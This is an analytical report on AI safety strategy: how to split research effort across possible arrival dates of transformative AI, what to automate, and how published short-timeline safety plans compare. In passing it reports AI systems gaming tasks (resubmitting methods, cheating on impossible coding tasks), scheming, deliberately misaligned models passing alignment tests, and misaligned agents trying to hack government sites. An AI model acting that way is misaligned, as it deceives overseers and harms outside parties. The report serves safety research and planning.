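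The best way to divide effort among the periods depends on how quickly returns diminish. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good, and a researcher's contribution is proportional to *w/x*, the period's weight divided by its share of effort. These contributions are equal across periods when the shares match the weights, so that split is best. If the good done grows with the square root of effort, doubling it takes four times the effort, and the best shares are proportional to the squares of the weights. For the earliest period, 44² is 1,936, which is 64% of the total of 3,042. The last column of the table assumes that returns diminish more steeply, so that each doubling of effort halves the remaining harm.

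| Period | Weight | Constant returns | Square root | Logarithmic | Harm halves with each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 44% | 100% | 64% | 44% | 34% |
| 2029–2032 | 24% | 0% | 19% | 24% | 25% |
| 2033–2036 | 19% | 0% | 12% | 19% | 22% |
| After 2036 | 13% | 0% | 6% | 13% | 18% |

Constant returns also make the plan sensitive to changes in the weights. If the advantage of earlier periods is halved, the weights become 24, 27, 21 and 28%, and all 100 researchers should switch to the period after 2036. With logarithmic returns, only about 20 would leave the earliest period.

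The model leaves out some important things. A project may achieve nothing until it has enough people, so six researchers who would be useful as one team might be useless if spread over six topics. Work for one date can also help at another. If Greenblatt is right that short-timeline work usually stays useful, early dates deserve more effort than the table shows. But some early work could backfire later. For example, export controls on chips might backfire if they push China to build its own chip industry.

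### Who should prepare for which date

A community can prepare for every arrival date without each member trying to do so. Suppose a researcher at an AI company could do 10 units of good a year by preparing for early arrival or 2 by preparing for late arrival, while a student could do 1 or 6. If both split their time evenly, they produce 5.5 units for early arrival and 4 for late arrival. If the researcher works only on early arrival and the student only on late arrival, they produce 10 and 6, so the community is better prepared for both.

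Delaney recommends that people at leading AI developers and in key government roles focus more on very short timelines, and that high-school students focus more on longer ones, even if they all assign the same probabilities to the possible arrival dates.

Ord thinks Greenblatt himself is right to focus on short timelines, but objects to advice that everyone should do only work that produces results within a year or so. Wiblin said he hadn't heard anyone go quite that far. Ord acknowledged that people who make such declarations may only want to shift the balance slightly, and that a slight shift might be good.

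Nobody coordinates which arrival dates people prepare for, so a community can end up with a bad mix even if each member's choice looks sensible. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, describes the mistake as treating one timeline as certain and letting everyone else make the same bet. To choose well, a person needs to know roughly what others are working on.

### The value of a slow project

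Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. The author has to plan it, find a publisher and write it. The publisher then takes about a year to print it, and readers need another year or more to act on it. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within those five years, so the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would have if it were certain to be in time. A quicker project would be better only if it could do more than 80% as much good as the finished book.

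Slow projects can do far more than that because some of them grow. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined. If a slow project would do ten times as much good as the quick alternative, and the risk that AI arrives early halves its expected value, it is still worth five times as much.

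Those examples are all successes, though. Anyone deciding whether to start a project also has to count the organizations that never grow and the books that few people read. A project that would achieve ten times as much as a safe one, but has a one-in-ten chance of success, is worth no more than the safe one.

The 80% figure also leaves out neglectedness. The field will probably have grown, and so be less neglected, by the time the book has its effect. Ord says in his essay that this can matter more than the risk of being too late. When Wiblin read him Greenblatt's arguments, Ord admitted that he may have focused too much on the chance that AI arrives first.

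MacAskill and Taylor's estimate that the effective altruism community grows by 10–25% a year gives a rough idea of the difference. A field growing at that rate becomes 1.6 to 3.1 times as large in five years. If returns are logarithmic, a contribution made at that point does between 62% and 33% as much good as it would today. Multiplying by Ord's 80% leaves the book with about 50% of its naive value at the slower growth rate and 26% at the faster one. The book would therefore have to be roughly two to four times as good as the quick alternative, compared with 1.25 times in Ord's first calculation. For someone who gives AI a 50% chance of arriving within five years, it would have to be three to six times as good.

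This discount fits a technical report better than a book that recruits people. If many of the newcomers joined because of a book, their arrival is part of the book's value. Ord says he meets many people working on the largest risks who were inspired by *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's survival.

He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for timelines. This seems reasonable overall, even with the larger discount, because people often have one option that is several times better than the next. But if a book is only slightly better than a quick project before the discount, the quick project should be chosen instead.

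### The dispute over the current mix

Ord thinks the field already hedges strongly against early arrival, and he sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than at long ones. He isn't sure whether this amounts to a bet on early arrival, because it is hard to know everything the field is doing. He thinks governments have the opposite problem, and a much bigger one, because they give far too little attention to the chance that AI will come soon.

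One commenter on his essay disagrees that the field hedges well. The commenter thinks too many people are trying to solve alignment and too few are trying to lengthen timelines, even though alignment is less likely to be solved in time if AI arrives sooner. Many others study problems besides alignment, but the commenter has seen almost no research reports on how to solve those problems on short timelines. The best answer the commenter knows of is to pause AI development.

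Ord and the commenter may both be right. Ord asks which dates people have in mind, while the commenter asks whether their work would succeed if AI arrived then. A field could aim most of its effort at 2028 and still be badly prepared for it, if most of that effort went into research that needs ten years. Work on slowing AI is also hard to assign to any one date, since it aims to move probability from early dates to later ones.

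Measuring how the field divides its effort between periods would help settle Ord's half of the dispute. Suppose 70% of the effort went to the period before 2029 and 5% to the period after 2036. With Levin's weights and logarithmic returns, the next person would do about four times as much good by working on the later period (13 ÷ 5 compared with 44 ÷ 70). If the shares were 35% and 25%, they would do more than twice as much good by working on the earlier period.

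Neither Ord nor the commenter gives figures, and Delaney says only that such an analysis could be interesting. Projects will be hard to label by period because some, such as a tool for detecting deception in AI systems, might help in both 2028 and 2038. A reader of Delaney's essay proposed a more useful format, a table that rates the leverage of each kind of work in each period. Comparing those ratings with actual effort would show where people could do a lot of good but few are trying.

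### Planning without agreed probabilities

Everything so far assumes the community can agree on a set of weights. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) uses the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where people don't know or can't agree on how actions, consequences and probabilities are related. Water, energy and coastal planners often face deep uncertainty and have developed methods for making decisions under it.

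In robust decision making, analysts test a plan against a wide range of plausible futures to find out where it fails. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to the mix of munitions a military should buy, a problem that resembles dividing researchers among possible AI arrival dates.

The table applies a small version of the test to the allocation example. It assumes square-root returns and shows what share of the best possible result each plan achieves, first with Levin's weights and then with the advantage of earlier periods halved.

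| Split of effort across the four periods | Levin's weights | Advantage halved |
|---|---|---|
| Everything before 2029 | 80% | 48% |
| 64, 19, 12 and 6% | 100% | 89% |
| 44, 24, 19 and 13% | 98% | 96% |
| Equal shares | 91% | 99% |

Putting everything into the earliest period is the worst plan in both columns, and it does very badly if Levin overestimates early leverage. The split of 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% is never more than 4% below the best plan, so people could accept it without first agreeing about leverage.

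Like minimax regret, the test compares shortfalls. Ord's objection is weaker here, because people who can't agree on the weights have no single expected value to maximize. But averaging the two sets of weights would give almost the same plan (44, 25, 15 and 16%), so in a case this simple the test mostly shows which assumption could ruin a plan.

Other methods let the plan change over time. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, by Marchau, Walker and colleagues, covers two of them, Dynamic Adaptive Planning and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways. An adaptive planner decides in advance what to monitor and which observations would make her change the plan. For example, a funder might spend heavily now on projects suited to early arrival dates, and commit to moving a third of that budget to slower projects if no company has automated most of its AI research by the end of 2029.

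This works best when warnings are public and early. A water planner can watch a reservoir fall for years, but outsiders may not see the best evidence about AI progress, as with METR's redacted report on Anthropic. Projects with a lot of work that must be done in sequence can't wait for a warning, so the funder has to fund some of them from the start.

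## What to do now and what to leave for AI-assisted work

Researchers who have decided how much weight to give each AI timeline still have to decide what to do first. Some safety work is worth far more if done now, while other work can wait until people understand the problem better and AI systems can do much of it.

### Early work and late work

Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) gives one main reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may discover that the danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem she was working on anyway. Ord found it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of research done later.

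Early work can be worth more if it changes what people do afterwards. Ord's examples are course setting (finding out that a field is heading the wrong way), self-improvement (such as taking a degree), and growth. He thought an hour of early movement building could produce a hundred hours of work later. He also thought that research whose steps must be done one after another might have to start early, but he was least certain about this because examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

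In 2014, Ord concluded that people should mostly set direction, build skills and recruit over the next decade, and leave most research on specific risks until later. That advice assumed plenty of time, since he relied on a survey of experts whose median date for human-level AI was 2040, more than 25 years away. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, so a new recruit has about twelve years to do enough work to justify the effort of recruiting her, and researchers can see the problem much more clearly than they could in 2014.

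Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, tried to quantify the argument that early arrival deserves extra weight because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. He compared a little extra work on the problem of AI arriving within 20 years with a little extra work on the problem of AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. His first model multiplies three ratios, for which he used the median guesses of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

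0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

The 0.22 is the probability of early arrival divided by the probability of late arrival. The 1.5 reflects how much better people can aim their work at the nearer problem. The 10 means that the later problem would eventually receive ten times as much work, so each extra unit would add only a tenth as much. On these guesses, extra work on early arrival did about three times as much good as extra work on late arrival.

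Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1% boost to a field today is still a 1% boost when the field's results are needed. The larger future workforce on the later problem is then no longer a reason to put off working on it. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, where 3 is the ratio of work already done on the two problems, which means that work on late arrival now does about one and a half times as much good as work on early arrival. He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. The guesses also varied a lot. One researcher guessed 1.4 instead of 10, which would be enough to make the first model favor late arrival too.

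His early period ran until 2035. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt now think AI will probably arrive by then, so they would replace 0.22 with a number above 1.

### A year of tenfold output

Ord and Cotton-Barratt were thinking about human researchers. If AI systems can do good safety research shortly before the critical period, they could provide far more labor than any recruitment drive could. Most leading AI companies have made AI-assisted safety research part of their safety strategy.

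Suppose a team of ten has three ordinary years, followed by one year in which AI labor multiplies its output by ten. The team produces 30 person-years of research in the first three years and the equivalent of 100 in the last, for a total of 130, compared with 40 without AI. If returns are logarithmic, an extra person-year of ordinary research today is worth 1/130 instead of 1/40, a bit less than a third as much.

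Engineering gains the least from being done now. Software that takes someone a year to write today would take her about five weeks with AI assistance in the final year of the timeline. Writing it now therefore saves only five weeks of later work, although the team may have good uses for it in the meantime.

Choosing good research questions is still worth doing now, even if AI will assist with the later work. Suppose a team would waste 30 of its 100 AI-assisted person-years on a badly chosen question. If one person could halve that waste by spending a year beforehand thinking about which question to pursue, she would save the team 15 person-years.

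Ways to check results also keep their value, because the tenfold figure assumes that people can check research ten times as fast as before. If checking takes up a fifth of the team's time and AI speeds up only the rest, a project that used to take a year takes 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10 = 0.28 years, and output rises by a factor of only 3.6. If the team has prepared tests that halve checking time, output rises by a factor of 5.6, which is worth another 20 person-years. Human review already became the bottleneck at Anthropic as its AI model Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

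Tasks that take a long time however much labor is available also remain worth doing now. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gives the examples of physical security, which can take months or years to improve, and a company's culture. He also expects safety teams to need support inside a company before it will give them scarce computing power. If a team needs 18 months to negotiate access to a developer's models and starts on the first day of a year of AI-assisted work, it will get access six months after that year ends.

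Money saved for AI labor keeps its value as well, and a half-finished theory might, if later AI systems can complete it.

### What AI researchers could do in 2026

The strongest evidence that AI can do useful safety research is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers, from Anthropic, its fellows program and Berkeley, used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that would fix ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), in small open models.

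Five AI researchers worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. It then posted the result for the other four to build on. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the AI researchers had never seen.

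For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The AI researchers beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans earned $150. But Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the AI's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

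Thirty new AI runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 runs without one. People had chosen the faults and the benchmarks before any of the runs began, so the AI only had to find a method that raised a score. The result therefore doesn't show that human direction has already lost its value.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet been through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Any plan in which each generation of AI helps align the next depends on weaker systems being able to do this for stronger ones. But the score covered only the ten faults, and nobody checked whether the gains would survive much more training.

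AI systems did much worse when they had no score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resembles its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate compute budget. The original authors graded the agents' papers as if for a top conference, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

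The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help. This surprised Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the agents lacked judgment. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents also tested good hypotheses on tiny datasets and then gave up on them. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

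Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the submissions. A repeat of one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area the company measured. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so outsiders can't easily check them. The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done.

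Anthropic had previously relied on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, the way it framed the questions, and the difficulty of answering such surveys accurately. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it. OpenAI has advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers weeks by helping to train a smaller model, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document OpenAI published about its models doesn't mention this.

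Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same split between execution and judgment. Claude can match or beat skilled people at running well-specified experiments, but is still far behind them at choosing goals. For now, the tasks that keep their value in the ten-person example are also the ones AI does worst.

### Which research speeds up first

More AI labor could make the world less safe if it speeds up capabilities research (work on making AI more powerful) before it speeds up safety research. Capabilities researchers can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change something and try again, but safety researchers can't give an AI system the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it will. They rely instead on indirect tests, and people can disagree about what the results mean. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) therefore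 expect tasks without clear measures of success to be more common in alignment than in capabilities research.

Chen and colleagues have a related worry about slow experiments. Their AI researchers could try hundreds of ideas because each experiment took only half an hour. But some faults may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, and each attempt to fix them would need many long runs.

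On the other hand, AI researchers can't improve a large model much without enough computing power to test their ideas, while a lot of safety research needs very little. Capabilities researchers may also lose some of their advantage in feedback, because once AI systems can reliably do week-long tasks, testing whether a new one is better could take weeks.

An informal forecast from January 2026 weighed these factors to score ten research areas on how easily AI could accelerate them. The capabilities areas averaged about 6.5 out of 10 and the safety areas 5.2, but the two groups overlapped. Testing for dangerous capabilities scored higher than improving the first, most expensive stage of training. Theoretical work on alignment scored lowest. The forecaster spent only about a week on it and chose the weights by judgment, so the order of the areas is more useful than the averages.

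Hobbhahn gives a similar order for safety research. He expects AI to help early with building evaluations, attacking models to find their weaknesses, and monitoring their behavior. In interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, AI could soon test small variations on existing methods, but inventing a new approach would be much harder. He also expects slow progress in scalable oversight, which tries to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, because the field still needs new concepts.

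The results of leaving safety work for AI depend partly on how companies allocate resources. In one week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development to safety. For AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure because safety research can take a lot of time but little computing power. Hobbhahn wants companies to use each new system for safety work first, and to give safety teams and other defenders early access.

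### Mistakes that reviewers don't catch

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that even a great deal of AI safety research could make people overconfident, without any AI system trying to sabotage the work. Developers train AI systems to produce research that human judges approve of. Where human judgment is unreliable, that training removes only the mistakes people notice.

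Combining many results can also create false confidence if they share assumptions. Suppose a company has five studies suggesting that a new model is safe, each with a 10% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all five mislead is 1 in 100,000. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 1 in 10. Copies of one AI system are especially likely to share assumptions because they share their training.

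Other sciences have often corrected such mistakes through later experiments. In alignment, a company might discover its mistake only after deploying a dangerous system.

The 2026 experiments are only somewhat reassuring. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to misrepresent results. But a low rate of detected cheating is weak evidence about undetected errors, and Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. Their argument is a strong reason to work now on ways to check research whose quality people can't easily judge, because AI labor will be much less useful without them.

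### Preparing to use AI labor

Hobbhahn thinks safety researchers should already be automating what they can. When he wrote, he thought AI could already carry out human-designed procedures in many areas, but he was much more skeptical that it could do the research itself, including coming up with ideas.

For example, a team could prepare tests that show whether a new model is deliberately underperforming and whether it can be trusted to monitor other models. When the model comes out, the team runs the tests. If the model passes, the team immediately has it look for weaknesses and monitor other systems. Hobbhahn also suggests writing up large numbers of well-defined research proposals, so that AI systems have useful work as soon as they are capable of it. In fields where many projects can run in parallel, he thinks some researchers should spend a meaningful amount of time writing proposals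 instead of doing the projects themselves.

He expects later AI systems to make almost all of this preparation obsolete, but it would still give safety researchers a head start of a few months or years, which they could use to make the next system safer. One reader worried that automating experiments without the underlying theory could help AI start improving itself before anyone knows how to keep a superintelligent system safe. Tools for automating safety research could also help capabilities researchers, so it may be better to keep some of them private.

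How much ordinary research to give up depends on how long the period of plentiful AI labor lasts. Hobbhahn thinks a period of three months to three years might largely determine how AI turns out. The table applies that range to the team of ten, again assuming three ordinary years, tenfold output afterwards and logarithmic returns.

| Length of AI-assisted period | Person-years before it | Equivalent person-years during it | Value of extra ordinary research now, compared with no AI help |
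|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 30 | 25 | 59% |
| 1 year | 30 | 100 | 31% |
| 3 years | 30 | 300 | 18% |

These figures hold only if the AI labor arrives on time and does trustworthy work. If there is a 50% chance of that in the one-year case, ordinary research keeps about 65% of its value. A researcher who is much better at running experiments than at anything else should therefore probably keep running them, but one who would be equally good at designing ways to check AI-written research should switch to that.

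## Safety plans written for transformative AI before 2030

Leaving safety research to AI systems works only if someone first builds trustworthy AI researchers. Several people and companies have published plans to do so within a few years.

Hobbhahn wrote *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025) for companies that expect to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches human experts at most mental work) by 2027. The same month, Josh Clymer published a playbook for an imaginary company called Magma, whose only aim is to prevent disasters on the scale of an AI takeover. Google DeepMind set out its strategy in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), and Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a way to align early AGI by trial and error.

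Two other proposals depend more on politics. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts plans by how much political will they need. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) proposes a deal between the United States and China. Both use the name "Plan A", but Greenblatt's is a broad category and the AI Futures Project's is one detailed scenario.

| Plan | Date assumed | Who must act | What must be true at the critical moment | Main problem if AI comes earlier | Main problem if AI comes later |
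|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn | 2027 | AI companies | The model is safe from theft, and the first AI that greatly speeds up research can't get away with deceiving its developers | Strong security takes years to build | The basic research he ranked second might have paid off |
| Clymer | Before early 2028 | One responsible company | Its AI researchers are as trustworthy and capable as the people they replace | The company has prepared too little | The company has raced for years without needing to |
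| Google DeepMind | No single date | The developer | The model is aligned, or other safeguards limit the harm | Some safeguards aren't ready | Safeguards may not suit newer designs |
| Anthropic | Within a couple of years | AI developers | Checks catch misaligned models, and the models aren't far smarter than people | There are too few independent checks | A better theory of alignment might have been possible |
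| Greenblatt, Plans A to D | None | Governments, the leading company or a few of its staff | The developer has enough time to make its AI safe | Governments have had less time to agree | Today's leading company may no longer lead |
| *AI 2040* | 2030 without a deal, 2040 with one | The US and Chinese governments | Each can check that the other is complying | There is no time to build the checks | The deal slows useful technology for little gain in safety |

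Most of these plans rely partly on monitoring and containing AI systems that nobody can yet show to be trustworthy.

### Reaching the first trustworthy AI researcher

In January 2025, Hobbhahn's median forecast was that AI would replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027, and that companies would run between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028. He thought even people with later medians should give this more than a 10% chance, and that this was enough to require a plan.

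He imagined a company that promises to follow his plan as long as it causes no more than three months' delay. He also made the conservative assumptions that safety researchers make no major breakthroughs, governments sign no major treaties, AI designs stay much the same, and nobody is willing to stop racing.

Under those conditions, he thinks a company must achieve at least two things. It must protect its model's weights (the numbers that make it up) so that nobody can steal them and the model can't copy itself elsewhere. It must also ensure that the first AI to speed up research by about ten times is not successfully scheming, which means pretending to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. The company could then use that AI to do 100 years' worth of human safety research in less than a year, and use the results to make the next model safe.

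Hobbhahn divides the work into two layers. Besides the safeguards already mentioned, the first layer includes keeping models' written reasoning honest and readable, studying when and why models scheme, building better tests and tightening security. The second contains better training methods, basic research in fields such as interpretability, openness about safety plans, and a culture that puts safety first. He ranks basic research lower because he thinks waiting for it is too risky with two or three years left.

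Hobbhahn admits that parts of the plan are in tension. He wants companies to accept twice the normal running costs, and up to five times for high-stakes uses, to keep their models' reasoning readable. But a company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to pay for this. And a company that starts work on security only when the danger is obvious will probably finish too late.

One reader objected that Hobbhahn's plan assumed governments would do nothing, and pointed out that the US government sometimes changes course quickly, as it did after the September 11 attacks. The assumption was reasonable for a minimal plan. A plan that assumed governments would act would include briefing senior officials, preparing for emergencies, and deciding what trailing companies should do if one company gets far ahead.

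Another reader thought Hobbhahn went too far in writing that any plan without the first layer would very likely end in catastrophe. The reader argued that a company that kept its model's reasoning honest and readable and checked it for signs of trouble would very likely stop the first AI researcher from scheming successfully, even without a second line of defense. Hobbhahn agreed to say instead that leaving out part of the first layer would create more risk than humanity should accept, but wouldn't necessarily cause a catastrophe. This matters to a company that can carry out only four of the six measures. If all six were strictly necessary, doing four would achieve nothing, but if each reduces the risk, the company should do the four that help most.

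Clymer also expects most safety progress to happen once AI can help. He therefore advises Magma to give up no more than about 5% of its AI development speed for safety at first. He says its safety staff should mostly use this period to prepare, by warning outsiders about the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and building security that could withstand attacks by governments.

This advice holds until AI makes the software side of AI research about three times as fast. Magma must then choose one of three goals. It can replace its researchers with AI agents that are at least as trustworthy and capable, including in their judgment about how their work will affect society. It can join other developers in a long pause, which Clymer prefers if possible. Or it can slow down alone and let its rivals overtake it, which would free resources for safety and make its warnings more credible.

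Some real companies may already be close to the point where Magma should consider slowing under Clymer's plan, since METR's range for Anthropic's speedup went up to three times. METR's figure isn't quite the same as Clymer's threshold, because it covers progress from all causes, but a company following his plan should already be deciding what to do next. But if transformative AI turns out to be ten years away, Magma will have hurried towards dangerous systems when it could have gone more slowly.

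Bowkis and colleagues, who drew partly on Clymer's plan, explain why the first AI researcher matters. In their simplified research program, Agent 0 provides the evidence that Agent 1 isn't scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on. If Agent 0 is scheming, people can't rely on any of the later evidence.

### Checking a model and trying again

"Putting up Bumpers" sets out Anthropic's strategy. It predicts that models able to automate much of AI research will arrive before anyone can reliably tell in advance whether a training method will produce an aligned model. It therefore recommends that developers train a model and then use several largely independent checks, the "bumpers", to look for signs of misalignment. If they find any, they should look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, change it and try again. Anthropic did this on a small scale with Claude 3.7,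 after partly trained versions cheated on coding tasks, and adjusting the training solved part of the problem.

This only works if misaligned models rarely pass all the checks. Suppose half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, and each misaligned model has a 2% chance of passing. If aligned models always pass, the first model to pass has about a 2% chance of being misaligned. If 95% of attempts produce misaligned models, that chance rises to about 28%, because the company tests many more misaligned models before it gets an aligned one. If the misaligned models' chance of passing is then raised from 2% to 20%, the chance that the first model to pass is misaligned rises to 79%.

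Repeated attempts can make the checks less reliable, since a developer may choose training methods that hide misalignment instead of removing it. The Anthropic author thinks a developer with a full set of excellent checks could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without much harm. With only two or three checks and some bad luck, a handful of attempts could be too many.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called Hacker-Opus. Anthropic also proposed other checks, which might still have caught these models. But the strategy assumes that some known technique can detect any dangerously misaligned early AGI, and the Hacker-Opus result makes that assumption less certain.

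The strategy is meant for models at about the level of human experts. A model much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might get past even good checks in ways no human tester had thought of. How long the strategy remains useful therefore depends more on takeoff speed than on the arrival date. Developers might rely on it for years if capabilities grow slowly, but a fast takeoff could make it obsolete within months.

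Google DeepMind's approach also tries to keep people who would misuse AI from accessing dangerous capabilities. To address misalignment, developers first try to build an aligned model through better oversight and training, then add safeguards around the model in case it is still misaligned. None of these measures depends on transformative AI arriving at a particular time.

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Google DeepMind's plan the best from any leading AI company but argues that it needs at least eight conditions to hold. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight would hold is only 43%. By contrast, a plan that needs only one of two independent approaches to work, each with a 70% chance, has a 91% chance of success. The company's two lines of defense provide some of this protection, though both could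 fail for the same reason. The post asks companies to publish what they would do if a step failed, and suggests that governments require different plans for different takeoff speeds.

### What companies had done by late 2026

Hobbhahn co-wrote the November 2026 report that described the Hacker-Opus result. He and his colleagues at Apollo Research examined how far AI companies had handed their research over to AI agents. They found that people still set the overall direction and made the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. But Anthropic's AI now writes more than 90% of the code the company adds to its codebase. Companies expect to finish the handover in 2027 or 2028, close to the dates Hobbhahn gave in early 2025.

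Human review has not kept up with the amount of AI activity. Anthropic's author argued that a misaligned model would struggle to hide, partly because people would routinely check samples of its work. By late 2026, the company's automated systems were flagging about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people were reviewing around 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people see at most about 0.0001% of all activity. A company can learn more from fifty well-chosen cases than from thousands of random ones, but reviewing them can't reveal problems that the automated systems fail to flag.

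Companies have therefore started relying on AIs to do research without meeting Hobbhahn's second condition, because they can't guarantee that their agents are aligned. Misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and other companies. Hobbhahn also hoped companies would use their first powerful AI researchers largely for safety. In July, safety got only about 12% of the computing power used for Anthropic's AI-driven research.

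Companies have made less progress on openness than Hobbhahn wanted. They publish information about how much research they hand over to AI, but only voluntarily and occasionally, and each uses its own measures. Hobbhahn and his co-authors now want governments to set a minimum reporting standard. This proposal partly answers the criticism that his 2025 plan left governments out.

### How much time political will can buy

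Greenblatt's framework starts from the time a developer can spend on safety before a rival overtakes it. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation gives the world about ten years for extensive safety work and a slow, controlled takeoff. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to make its AI trustworthy enough to take over the research, even if the result is "janky".

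Plan D has almost no lead time. A small team inside a company tries to reduce the risk with little computing power and little support from the company's leaders. *Ten people on the inside*, from Redwood Research, recommends developing low-budget safety techniques to prepare for this case. It also suggests that responsible companies that have fallen behind do safety research the leading company could adopt. Greenblatt adds a Plan E for a world where almost nobody at the companies is trying to reduce the risk, so the priority is to create political will.

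Hobbhahn's three-month limit would put his company near the bottom of Plan C. A company unwilling to use its lead for safety would be in Plan D, even if its lead were longer.

Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will* reports his estimate for Plan D, which is roughly today's situation, as about 45%. That post uses the figures to argue for building political will, while Greenblatt concludes that people should focus mainly on making Plans C and D work.

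His figures allow a rough comparison between research and political campaigning. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world ends up with Plan D. Research that cuts Plan D's risk from 45% to 40% would then lower the overall risk by 2.5 percentage points. A political campaign would have to move about 6.6 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A to lower the overall risk by the same amount. Someone who can advise an AI company's safety team probably has a better chance of reducing Plan D's risk, while a well-connected diplomat might be able to make Plan A that much more likely.

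The framework applies whether transformative AI arrives in 2028 or 2035, because six months of lead time is useful either way. But the date affects which plans are possible. Governments have little time to negotiate the agreement that Plan A needs if AI arrives in 2028. A 2035 arrival gives them longer, but people who joined today's leading company to help with Plan C may find that another company is ahead by then.

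### A US–China deal lasting until 2040

The AI Futures Project presents *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. Its authors, who include Kokotajlo and Greenblatt, think superintelligence would arrive in 2030 in their scenario if the two governments did nothing. The scenario resembles Greenblatt's Plan A, though one of its authors says they wrote the supplement on aligning AI from a "Plan C perspective", with much less time available.

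Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down existing chips, 98.5% of which the AI Futures Project estimates they could find. The governments then move the chips to data centers that both sides can inspect. The monitoring technology for this would take one or two years to get ready.

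In the early 2030s, both countries together raise the limit on how capable companies can make their AI. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of the most brilliant people. The AI systems stay inside secure data centers and work on alignment and other problems. Around 2040, if people are very confident that the systems are aligned, they give the systems final authority over powers such as launching nuclear weapons, while humans keep control of ordinary policy. The systems then begin to build superintelligence.

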